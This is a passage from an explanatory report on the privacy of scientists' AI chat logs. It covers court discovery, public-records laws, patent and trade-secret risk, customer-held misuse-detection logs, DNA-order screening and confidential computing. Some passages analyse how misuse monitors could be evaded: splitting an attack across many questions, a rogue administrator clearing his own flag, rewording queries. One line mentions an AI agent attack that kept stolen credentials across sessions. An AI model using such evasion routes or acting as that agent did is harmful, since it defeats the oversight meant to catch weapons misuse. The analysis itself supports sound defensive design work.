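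The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, and none came from business, education or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). They therefore predated the preservation order. OpenAI had them because it ordinarily keeps personal chats until users delete them, so chats that a scientist had promptly deleted would probably not have been in the sample.

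OpenAI removed identifying details from the chats, and the court allowed only the other side's lawyers and people working with them to see the logs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. But removing names does little to hide an invention, and each log was a whole conversation. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* describes a similar case brought by music publishers, in which the court ordered Anthropic to hand over five million records that each held one prompt and its answer. OpenAI argued that such records were less revealing than whole conversations.

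eWeek reports that OpenAI held "tens of billions" of consumer logs. If the total was 20 billion, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a scientist with 100 conversations had about a 10% chance that at least one would be in the sample. The chance that a lawyer actually read it was far lower, and lower still that a competitor learned anything from it.

#### The virologist's own lawsuits

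A lawsuit involving the virologist's own company would be more dangerous. A competitor challenging her patent could demand her AI chats from the company. The competitor's lawyers would look for any doubts she expressed when comparing her method with earlier patents. If the company stored the log itself and held the only encryption key, a court could order the company to decrypt it.

A scientist can normally keep a discussion with her lawyer secret, but American courts have disagreed about whether similar discussions with chatbots are protected. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had made with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and the judge reasoned that the defendant could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use and disclose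 his data. That month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who had filed a lawsuit hand over material about her use of ChatGPT in the case. He treated the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing her notes to her opponent. The two cases involved different legal protections, and neither ruling binds other courts.

### Public-records requests

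Many countries and US states let the public request records that public employees create at work. In 2025, a journalist used Washington State's law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in Everett and Bellingham. *New Scientist* used the UK's freedom of information law that year to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

There seems to be no reported case of someone obtaining a university researcher's AI chats through a public records request. But people have often requested scientists' emails under public records laws, which could also apply to chats. In 2014, Virginia's Supreme Court let the University of Virginia withhold emails by the climate scientist Michael Mann under an exemption for unpublished research. Two climate scientists at the University of Arizona later had to give up emails in a similar dispute. In 2022, the campaign group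 US Right to Know sued the University of North Carolina for records of the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric, after the university withheld thousands of pages.

Research exemptions differ between states, and a query log could be hard to sort. An email usually has one subject, but a virologist might use one long chat to discuss unpublished data, complain about a reviewer and draft a letter to a regulator. The university might have to read the whole conversation to decide which parts to release.

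Scientists can't reliably avoid these laws by using a personal account. In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), California's Supreme Court held that messages about public business can be public records even if an employee keeps them on a private account. State rules may also require universities to keep some records for a set time, so a scientist who deletes a chat to keep it private could break the law.

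The virologist works for a private company, so nobody could use these laws to request her chats directly. But if she collaborated with a public university, someone could request her collaborator's chats.

### Readers inside the company

Dragos's study also found signs that people had read a prompt. Twenty-four days after the team sent it, somebody posted its secret link in Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app. Within two minutes, people opened the link on three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt. These people may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. If so, the provider still had the text and shared part of it in a group chat.

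Contractors can read conversations for quality control as well as for safety. *Business Insider* reported in August 2025 that contractors reviewing conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and other personal details. Reading chats was their job, so a user's secrets can reach strangers without a breach or any violation of the company's rules.

### When deletion would have helped

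| Case | What the outsider reached | Would immediate deletion have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI's samples | Stored prompts | Yes |
| Largest breach found by Dragos | Requests on arrival, probably | No |
| NEAR AI's server | Requests during processing | No |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Stored conversations | Yes, before the court's order |
| City officials in Washington State | Stored chats | Yes, but records rules might forbid it |
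| Link posted on Feishu | A stored copy | Yes, if the provider had really deleted it |

Courts, requesters and later thieves can get old questions only if they have been stored. Someone who breaks into a server that stores nothing can read only what passes through while they have access. That might be one day of the virologist's questions instead of a month's, and one day's might not reveal the whole invention.

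### Whether a query makes an invention public

To get a patent, an inventor must show that the invention is new. Under the US Patent Act, an invention generally isn't new if it was in a printed publication, in public use, on sale or "otherwise available to the public" before the inventor applied. But the inventor has one year to apply after disclosing it herself. The European Patent Convention has no such general grace period, so a public disclosure even the day before filing can defeat a European patent.

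Under settled law in both systems, an inventor can disclose an invention to someone who has agreed to keep it secret. Business contracts with AI providers usually include confidentiality terms, so a query on a business account should normally be safe. Personal accounts are less clear, because a privacy policy limits what a provider does with personal data but may not promise to keep an invention secret.

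#### Private chats

To decide whether a document has been published, US courts ask whether interested people could have found it with reasonable effort. In *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), an appeals court decided that scientists had published their invention by displaying slides on poster boards for about three days in total, because experts could freely read and copy them. A private chat is very unlikely to count as published, because nobody outside the provider can search it.

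A challenger might instead cite *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881). An inventor had given improved corset springs to a friend without restriction, and she wore them for years. The US Supreme Court called this public use even though nobody could see the springs. The comparison is weak because the friend was using the invention, whereas an AI provider only processes a description of it.

European law is stricter in principle, because telling one person who is free to pass the information on can make an invention public. An opponent could argue that this applies to an AI provider with no duty of secrecy. The inventor could reply that software processed the text and nobody at the company understood it, or that the circumstances implied confidentiality. Both arguments are speculative, because no American or European court appears to have decided whether an ordinary private AI query makes an invention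 public.

#### Training and shared links

If the provider trained a model on the query, the model might later describe the invention to someone else. To defeat the patent this way, a challenger would probably have to show that ordinary users could have got the invention from the model before the filing date. That would be hard to prove, especially after the provider had replaced the model.

The US grace period also covers disclosures by people who got the information from the inventor, so the virologist would have a year to file after such a leak. European law excuses a leak only in narrow circumstances, chiefly an "evident abuse" against the applicant, and only if she files within six months. That exception would probably apply if a thief published her method, but probably not if the leak came from a provider that trained on her chats with her permission.

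A chat that the user has made public is a much clearer case. In July 2025, *Fast Company* found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, perhaps without realising what the box did. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. An invention described in one of those chats could well count as published from the day people could find the chat.

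The US Patent and Trademark Office warned patent lawyers in April 2024 that AI tools might retain their clients' confidential information or use it for training. It added that sending technical details to servers abroad could create export-control problems. These can arise even if the provider deletes the text immediately.

The virologist can avoid most of the patent risk by filing before she asks detailed questions. In the US, she can start with a provisional application, which is cheaper than a full one and secures her filing date for a year. She can usually rely on that date in Europe too. The provisional application protects only what it describes, so improvements she works out with the AI tool afterwards would be exposed until she filed again.

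### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, so companies keep some knowledge as trade secrets instead. The virologist's company might patent the weakened virus but keep secret how it grows the virus cheaply. Her failed experiments could also be trade secrets, since a competitor who read about them would avoid wasting months repeating them.

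The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's trade-secrets directive has a similar requirement. Neither requires perfect security. If a thief steals the query log but doesn't disclose its contents, the company can still have a trade secret and sue the thief. Once the information becomes generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, although the company may still be able to claim damages.

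The terms the company itself accepted pose a harder problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If the virologist used a personal account that allowed training, a competitor could argue that her company had disclosed its secret in this way. *Heppner* would support the competitor's view of consumer terms, although that case was about privilege. The company could answer that a private exchange with a machine hadn't revealed the secret to anyone who could use it.

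Courts have said little about this, and "reasonable" depends on the circumstances. A company would have a stronger case if it had bought business accounts with confidentiality terms, turned off training on its data, told staff what they could enter and enforced the rule. Its case would be weaker if it had formally banned chatbots while everyone used personal accounts. Choosing zero data retention (ZDR) would help show that the company had been careful, but the law doesn't require ZDR.

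### Patients, sponsors and peer review

Some information in a scientist's query belongs to other people, and she can break a duty to them by sending it even if nothing leaks and the provider deletes it immediately.

US hospitals and other organisations covered by the health privacy law HIPAA generally need a special contract with a technology company before it can handle identifiable patient data for them. Without one, pasting a patient's record into a chatbot is probably an unlawful disclosure. Properly removing the identifying details can solve the problem, but deleting only the name may not, because dates, locations and rare conditions can also identify someone. HIPAA may not apply directly to the virologist's company, but if a hospital supplied the virus samples, its agreement with the company probably limits where she can send the accompanying data.

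In March 2025, a contractor for a government agency in New South Wales, Australia, uploaded a spreadsheet about a flood recovery programme to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet contained personal details of up to 3,000 people, including some health information. When the agency disclosed the upload that October, it had found no evidence that anyone outside had obtained the data, but it still had to investigate and notify the people affected.

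Research contracts create similar duties. A drug company that sponsors a university study often forbids the laboratory from sharing its confidential information with third parties without permission. Whether an AI provider counts as a third party depends on the contract's wording, and older contracts may not address this. The sponsor could claim a breach as soon as a scientist sent the information to an AI tool, though it might struggle to prove any financial loss.

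Funders have set clearer rules for peer review. In June 2023, NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write their critiques. It reasoned that nobody could guarantee where such tools would send or save the data, or who would see it. The ban applies even if a reviewer uses a zero-data-retention (ZDR) account. That December, the US National Science Foundation barred reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools it had not approved.

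Peer review also exposes scientists who have chosen their own tools carefully. Suppose the virologist's company applied for an NIH small-business grant and a reviewer broke the rule by pasting the application into a personal Claude account. The safety software might flag the description of how the virus grows, and Anthropic could then keep the text for up to two years, probably without the virologist ever finding out.

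## Logs that the customer holds and only machines read

A provider can't leak a query log or hand it to a court if it doesn't have the log. After Anthropic's 30-day rule upset business customers in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that uses a customer-held log, which is a query log stored in infrastructure the customer controls. The provider's software still searches the log for misuse across many requests, but its staff do not read it.

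### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, reports that the rollout to API customers began on 22 September, and summarises OpenAI's guide to setting it up. If the virologist's company used the system with zero data retention (ZDR), it would work like this:

1. The company provides storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft Azure account. Its deletion rules must leave the records alone for 30 days.
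2. The virologist sends a question, and a safety classifier checks it, as under ordinary ZDR.
3. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the company's storage. The record expires after 30 days.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, the company receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
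6. OpenAI decides whether to act. The company can appeal by sending it the relevant text, but doesn't have to share anything.

OpenAI therefore doesn't record everything the virologist asks. It would probably log her questions about what makes the virus grow, but might not log those about patents. This exposes less of her work than a full log would, but could make detection harder. Suppose an attacker spreads a project over 200 questions, none of which looks suspicious alone. If OpenAI sampled 1% of requests (an invented figure), the log would contain only about two of them, too few to reveal a pattern.

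#### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles a record so that only someone with the right key can read it. A customer-managed key is one the customer controls and can withdraw. According to Convective, when such keys are turned on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record. OpenAI's systems still have to decrypt the text to examine it, so the customer must let them use its key. The arrangement mainly protects the customer against someone who copies the stored files.

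To investigate an alert, the company might also have to keep its own log of its staff's questions, which would create another copy of the virologist's work. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts using information in their own systems. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia cautions that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record for businesses.

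#### The version stored at OpenAI

Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", OpenAI holds the encrypted logs itself. It may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.

In August, OpenAI described this kind of storage as encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. OpenAI's current documentation still allows human review where the law requires it. For text, as opposed to images of suspected child abuse, this exception would matter only if OpenAI could decrypt the logs. If it can't, a court could get only encrypted data from it. A company that receives notice of Private Retention should therefore ask who can decrypt its logs before continuing to use the model.

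### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its system on 1 September. *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported in November that the first customers had it, and *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public beta began on 23 November.

Anthropic's log seems to be more complete than OpenAI's. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, organisations store the model's inputs and outputs, apparently all of them, in their own cloud accounts. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data is there.

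Automated systems then search a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Anthropic did not give the window's length in its September announcement. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, but there is presumably a minimum retention period, because the software would have nothing to search if a customer deleted everything after an hour.

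When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from storage or feed it into their existing system for security alerts. The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi.

Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could presumably hold its own log and still allow Anthropic's staff to review flagged conversations. If a company reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment. The company then has to trust Amazon or Google with the automated review.

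### Who can read what

The last column assumes that the customer has turned on all three of Anthropic's options.

| Stage | OpenAI, customer's storage | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, customer's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers | OpenAI's software reads the text | OpenAI's software reads the text | Software run by Anthropic or the cloud provider reads the text |
| The system stores a record | Flagged exchanges and a sample, in the customer's account | Flagged exchanges and a sample, at OpenAI | Inputs and outputs, in the customer's account |
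| Software searches for patterns | No OpenAI staff can read the text | No OpenAI staff can read the text, unless the law requires it | No Anthropic or cloud provider staff can read the text |
| Software raises a flag | OpenAI's staff see a category and severity | OpenAI's staff see a category and severity | The customer's security team reads the transcript |
| The customer disputes the flag | It can send OpenAI the text | It can send OpenAI the text | Its own team can clear the flag and report back |

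A customer can see records arriving in its own account, log each time software opens one, and withdraw its key. But it can't tell whether the provider made another copy while the model was answering, or whether an engineer could get into the review software. The virologist can usually check even less, since her employer controls the account.

Gogia considered OpenAI's design feasible but thought it would be hard to verify. The Next Web noted that the technical details were not public when OpenAI announced the design. OpenAI has since published its guide and a technical white paper. Outsiders can examine both for weaknesses in the design, but they can't confirm from documents what software a server is running.

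In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that technical measures can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. One such measure is remote attestation, in which a computer supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because the customer has to check the software again whenever the provider changes it.

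A company could also plant bait, as Dragos did, by including a unique link in questions likely to raise a flag. A visit to the link would suggest that a person or an undisclosed program had read the text. If nobody visited, the company would learn little, because a careful reader wouldn't click. Neither design stops a thief who copies requests as they arrive, as someone probably did in the largest breach Dragos found.

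### When the administrator is the misuser

The person planning an attack could be the administrator who manages the company's storage, keys and security alerts. Under Anthropic's design, he might receive the Safety Case about himself and could report that the activity was legitimate, and nobody at Anthropic could open the conversation to check. A thief with his password could do the same, although the system is meant to detect stolen credentials. Anthropic's September announcement includes no procedure for dealing with a customer that ignores a flag or lies about it.

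OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can suspend the account without asking him. Its index might also help it notice if he had deleted a record early. But OpenAI would have only a category and a severity. If he called it a false alarm and declined to share the text, OpenAI would have to either believe him or cut off a company that was probably innocent. Most flags are probably false, so believing him would usually be right, but an attacker could take advantage of that.

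A provider could require each company to name two people in different departments to receive alerts. It could also refuse requests whenever its software couldn't reach the log. Neither step would help much if the company had only one employee or if all its staff were involved in misuse. In those cases, the provider would have to rely mainly on its checks before granting access and on the filters that still examine each request.

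### When the flag goes to her employer

Wrongly flagged virologists are probably a much more common problem than rogue administrators. Under Anthropic's ordinary terms, a flag could lead a stranger at Anthropic to read a virologist's questions. If her company held the log, the reader would work for that company, which already owns the invention. That person might know that the company makes vaccines and could clear her within minutes. Many of Anthropic's customers wanted their own staff to review flagged queries, partly because those staff were already authorized to see restricted material such as drug-safety reports.

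But her employer has more power over her than an AI provider does. The provider can close her account, while the employer decides her pay and whether she keeps her job. She might not want her manager to read her early mistakes, or her doubts about whether the company's method is new. If she suspected the company of hiding a safety problem, she would have a strong reason not to ask the tool how to report it. Even if it left out the text of her queries, an alert linking her name to possible biological misuse could damage her reputation among the people who saw it.

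There is little direct evidence on whether employees would hold back, and the study of Google searches could not separate fear of an employer from fear of the government.

The decision rule for a single question, applied here with invented figures, shows how much could depend on the employer. In the earlier example, the answer was worth $400 to the virologist, and she estimated a 5% chance of a flag after hearing about another scientist's suspension. Suppose a customer-held log halves her expected cost of a leak, from $200 to $100.

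| How the employer handles a flag | What a flag would cost her | Expected cost of a flag | Expected cost of a leak | Total | Does she ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who knows the project clears it quickly | $2,000 | $100 | $100 | $200 | Yes |
| Security staff investigate and inform her manager | $16,000 | $800 | $100 | $900 | No |

In the second case, the chilling effect now comes from the employer rather than the provider. The scientist can't avoid it as easily, because changing jobs is harder than changing AI tools. She could use a personal account at home, but then the provider would hold the log again, and the company's secret would be less safe than with the work account.

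Employers could already see some AI activity. Anthropic's Compliance API sends records of Claude use to an organisation's security tools, but according to Anthropic's support page, the records exclude conversation text from the Claude Platform, its service for developers. A company could always record that text with its own software. Anthropic's new system gives it a store of conversations even if it never decided to monitor its scientists.

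The company could make this less intimidating by sending biology flags to its biosafety officer instead of the virologist's manager. It could also let the virologist see and answer each flag, and forbid managers from using the log to judge her performance.

### Storage, staff and eligibility

Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing, reading and moving the data. Storage should be cheap for a business that mostly sends text. If a company makes 100,000 requests a day and each exchange takes up 20 kilobytes, 30 days of records come to 60 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about $2 a month.

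Reviewing flags is likely to cost much more. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. In the earlier example, the software wrongly flagged one in four people who worked on dangerous microbes. At that rate, a company with eight such scientists would have two of them wrongly flagged, and someone who understood virology would have to review both cases.

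A customer's own reviewer would probably never see a real attempt to build a weapon, and so would get little practice at recognising one. A provider's reviewers can compare flags from many customers, which may help them notice something that would look harmless at a single company. Customers lose some of this expertise when they take over the review. Gogia argued that zero data retention moves the forensic burden rather than removing it.

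A laboratory without a security team would have to decide who receives the flags. In an academic group of six, the obvious choice is the group's head, who also has the most influence over everyone's career. A university's central security office would be more independent but know less about viruses.

Most small groups can't use either system yet. OpenAI's version requires approval for zero data retention (ZDR) and some technical work to set up storage. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that filling in the form does not guarantee access. In September, Anthropic planned to include Claude Enterprise, the product it provides under campus licences, but Pogorelec did not list it among the services available in the November beta. Neither the September plan nor Pogorelec's list included the free Team plan for scientists.

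A small company that did qualify would have to protect its own logs. Together AI lost customers' prompts after a credential leaked, and a vaccine company with a dozen employees may not guard its credentials any better.

### Whether this is still zero retention

Some commentators object to calling either arrangement zero data retention. The Stack noted that Anthropic still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. MindStudio, an AI software vendor, called this "closer to zero data custody", because Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the data. Convective made a similar point about OpenAI, whose customers now hold up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges that the customers' own policies have to cover.

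The extra copy could also hurt the virologist's company in a patent dispute, because a competitor could demand conversations that the company would not have kept under ordinary ZDR.

The providers reply that software can't detect a pattern across requests without a record of the earlier ones. Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organisations described in Anthropic's September threat report. In that attack, an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Providers also define zero retention by what they keep and what their staff can see. Wells Fargo welcomed Anthropic's design because the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

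The name is accurate by that definition, but it is misleading for a scientist, who could easily take "zero" to mean that nobody has a copy of her question.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers, which gives both a reason to emphasise privacy. In its August preview, OpenAI criticised unnamed rivals that required customers to let them retain sensitive content. Anthropic relaxed its own rule two weeks later. Both companies also publicised praise from customers who had helped with the designs. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes one who said of OpenAI, "They listen, they take action".

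These endorsements are good evidence that the systems suit large organisations, but customers cannot easily judge whether the systems catch attackers. Neither company's announcement compares how much misuse the new system detects with how much human reviewers found in ordinary logs. A provider will quickly notice if it loses customers over privacy, but it may never learn of an attack that its software missed. Neither system covers scientists on personal plans, so they have gained nothing from this competition so far.

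## Encrypted screening, protected hardware and local models

With customer-held logs, the customer stores the virologist's questions, but the provider's software still has to read them. Other methods hide the question or limit what anyone can learn from a log. Biologists and cryptographers developed one such method for companies that make DNA to order, whose customers also want to keep unpublished work secret.

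### Screening DNA orders without revealing them

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a synthesis company and receive the DNA by post. Many companies voluntarily compare orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. MIT Media Lab describes two problems with this screening. So many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones that human experts have to examine flagged orders one by one. The list of pathogens is also public, so adding a new threat to it would give attackers a blueprint.

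SecureDNA, a free system launched in late 2022, screens DNA orders against a list of hazards and is meant to keep both the orders and the list secret. It cuts each order into overlapping stretches as short as 30 letters and looks for exact matches in the list. The list also includes altered versions of the hazards that would probably still work, so an attacker can't reliably escape detection by changing a letter or two.

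Suppose a customer orders GATTACA, the system checks stretches of four letters, and the list of hazards contains TTAC.

1. The synthesis company's software cuts the order into GATT, ATTA, TTAC and TACA.
2. It turns each stretch into a number with a public formula. TTAC becomes 4.
3. It multiplies the 4 by a random number, 10, and sends the result, 40, to two key servers.
4. Each server holds part of a secret key. One multiplies 40 by 2 and returns 80, and the other multiplies it by 3 and returns 120.
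5. The software adds these to get 200, then divides by its random number to get 20. This is 4 multiplied by the whole key, 5, which neither server knows.
6. It sends 20 to the database, where every hazard has already gone through the same multiplication. The database finds 20 on its list and reports a match.

In this toy version, anyone who saw the 40 and the 80 could work out part of the key by dividing. The real system uses operations that are easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse.

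| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Synthesis company | The whole order, and which publicly known hazard it matches |
| Key servers | Disguised numbers that don't reveal the sequence |
| Database | Scrambled stretches, whether they match, and how many matches each company or machine has had |

The synthesis company has to know the sequence because it makes the DNA. A laboratory can avoid sharing the sequence with the company by buying a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on site. Then only scrambled stretches of the sequence leave the building for screening.

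#### Speed and errors

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), by SecureDNA's developers, reports tests on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the US, Europe and China. A Raspberry Pi, a small, very cheap computer, screened more than 100 letters a second on each processor core, so a gene of 1,500 letters would take at most about 15 seconds.

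Long exact matches rarely happen by chance. There are 4³⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible stretches of 30 DNA letters. If a hypothetical database held a billion of them, a random stretch would have less than a one in a billion chance of matching. Real DNA isn't random, and harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so the developers removed entries that also appeared in harmless organisms. They estimated that the database could grow to 10¹⁴ entries and still produce only about one random false alarm a month.

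The number of threats the system would miss is harder to estimate, because no test set can cover everything an attacker might design. The developers tested the system on sequences from every species on the US, EU and Australia Group control lists, and on sequences they had lightly disguised.

Some matches come from legitimate orders. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine might need DNA from dangerous bird flu strains. Its biosafety officer can issue a digital exemption for the strains the laboratory has permission to study. When a virologist uses the exemption, the system alerts her own institution to the order by notifying the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

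*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the database and key servers never confirmed whom they were communicating with. An attacker who tricked a synthesis company into connecting to a corrupted server could get around the query limits and start working out what was on the secret list. The developers fixed this in version 1.1.0. The flaw threatened the list more than customers' orders, which would have stayed secret even if the system's ordinary connection encryption had failed.

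An attacker can more easily get around the system by using a company that doesn't screen, or by buying a synthesiser for less than $50,000. Sherman and colleagues knew of no law that required screening.

### Records that stay sealed until an emergency

AI tools can now design proteins that resemble nothing in nature, so screening for similarity to known pathogens may not catch a dangerous one. In *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church proposed, as a partial remedy, a log of every synthesised sequence, encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Investigators could query the log only in exceptional circumstances, under criteria set in advance. If a new biological threat appeared, they could trace its DNA to whoever had ordered it.

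Baker and Church hoped that the log would also deter attackers. They thought attackers could be traced because nobody is likely to create a dangerous agent at the first attempt, so earlier orders should leave a trail. The log offers less protection if the attacker doesn't care about being caught, or if the first successful attempt is also the first that anyone notices.

SecureDNA's developers suggested storing the scrambled stretches and dividing the old keys among trusted parties, who would release them after a catastrophe. In the toy example, investigators who had identified TTAC as a new threat would multiply its number by the old key and search the records for the result, 20, without having to read anyone else's order.

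An AI provider could seal its query logs in a similar way, but they would be much harder to search. After a biological attack, investigators may have the pathogen and so an exact sequence to look for. But they wouldn't know what words the attacker had typed, so they might have to open thousands of conversations, including the virologist's. Sealed logs would be more useful if the police already had a suspect and wanted the history of one account. The provider couldn't use them to detect an attack in preparation, because software can't look for patterns in records that nobody can open.

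### Why a conversation is harder to match than a gene

Encrypted matching works for DNA because the same stretch of DNA always produces the same scrambled number. Questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently, such as "Why does my virus grow poorly?" and "What is limiting replication?", would usually produce different numbers, so an attacker could evade a list of forbidden questions by rewording them. If an attacker and a virologist typed the same words, their numbers would be identical, and matching could not show which of them meant harm.

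DNA screening detects whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, but it doesn't judge the customer's intent. A biosafety officer decides whether the customer should receive the order. The danger in a conversation with an AI model is less definite because it depends on the user's existing knowledge, her earlier questions and the model's answers.

Synthesis companies have their own version of the cross-session problem. An attacker can order fragments from several companies and join them without any company seeing the whole sequence. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that preventing this will require tracking fragments across all companies. It also predicts that newly designed proteins will gradually make screening less effective, and suggests offering protein design tools only through APIs and logging hazardous designs so that screeners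 can look for them. This would give the tools' operators a new reason to record scientists' sequences.

AI tools could still use encrypted matching to screen any sequence in a query. If the virologist pasted her altered gene into a hosted design tool, software could compare it with the list of hazards without showing the gene to whoever kept the list. To screen the rest of her question, the provider needs software that can interpret the text.

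Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so in principle a model could answer a question that stayed encrypted throughout. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls such cryptographic methods impractical so far for large language models. On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released a preview of a model that works this way. It produces two tokens (short pieces of text) a second, according to De Poorter's *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a 300-word answer would take more than three minutes, and it would come from a fairly small model.

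Belfort's design also makes monitoring almost impossible. Only the user has the key to the output, so Belfort couldn't read the result of a safety classifier run in the same way.

### Protected hardware

*OTRO* (2026), a paper on private AI services, describes protected hardware as the most practical option today. In this approach, called confidential computing, the computer decrypts the question only inside an area isolated by the processor, which encrypts that area's memory with keys the computer's operator does not have.

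Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a user's software can check the machine before sending anything:

1. The provider publishes its source code and a "fingerprint" of the finished program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded and signs it, using a key that leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
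3. The virologist's app checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the app encrypts her question so that only the sealed program can read it.
5. The model answers inside the sealed area, and the program encrypts the answer before sending it back.

Unlike a customer-held log, this could help rule out hidden copying while the model is answering. A safety classifier can also run in the sealed area. If the published code allowed only a category and a severity to leave, the virologist's company would no longer have to rely on the provider's assurance that nothing else did. Tetali similarly argues that confidential computing can support safeguards as well as privacy. But a provider may not want to publish its classifier, because attackers could study it for weaknesses. It might instead let independent auditors examine the code and vouch for the fingerprint.

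Protected hardware can now run AI models with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, and systems with standard software settings lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company and did not test whether the protection was secure. A 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, reports similarly low losses of under 7% for a small model and almost nothing for a larger one.

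#### Who offers it

Apple has used its own version, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple describes extending it to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. Google and Meta also have versions in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

Business customers have fewer options from the leading AI companies. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that OpenAI has not announced a price, and that it presents Private Inference and zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing as two halves of one package. The Canadian company Cohere already sells a service that gives each customer a separate system. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts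 AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added confidential computing in September and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

#### How it has failed

Phala, which runs all its models on protected hardware, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after Moore's experiment with bait prompts. Miller argues that the hardware should have stopped the theft, but the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the sealed area.

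In NEAR AI's breach that month, the hardware worked, but the program inside it had an administrative function with no password, and a second bug let an outsider reach that function. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August without realising how someone could exploit it. Attestation can show which program is running, but people still have to check whether that program is safe.

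Venice, which resells access to protected models, had a different weakness. The key for encrypting answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. He knew of only one professional audit of the software these smaller services use.

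In a side-channel attack, someone outside the sealed area infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes, which can work even if the program has no flaw. Apple says this is why it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses, and requires checks from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. The virologist's small company couldn't do this itself, so it would have to trust someone else's inspection.

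### Summarising use without showing individual chats

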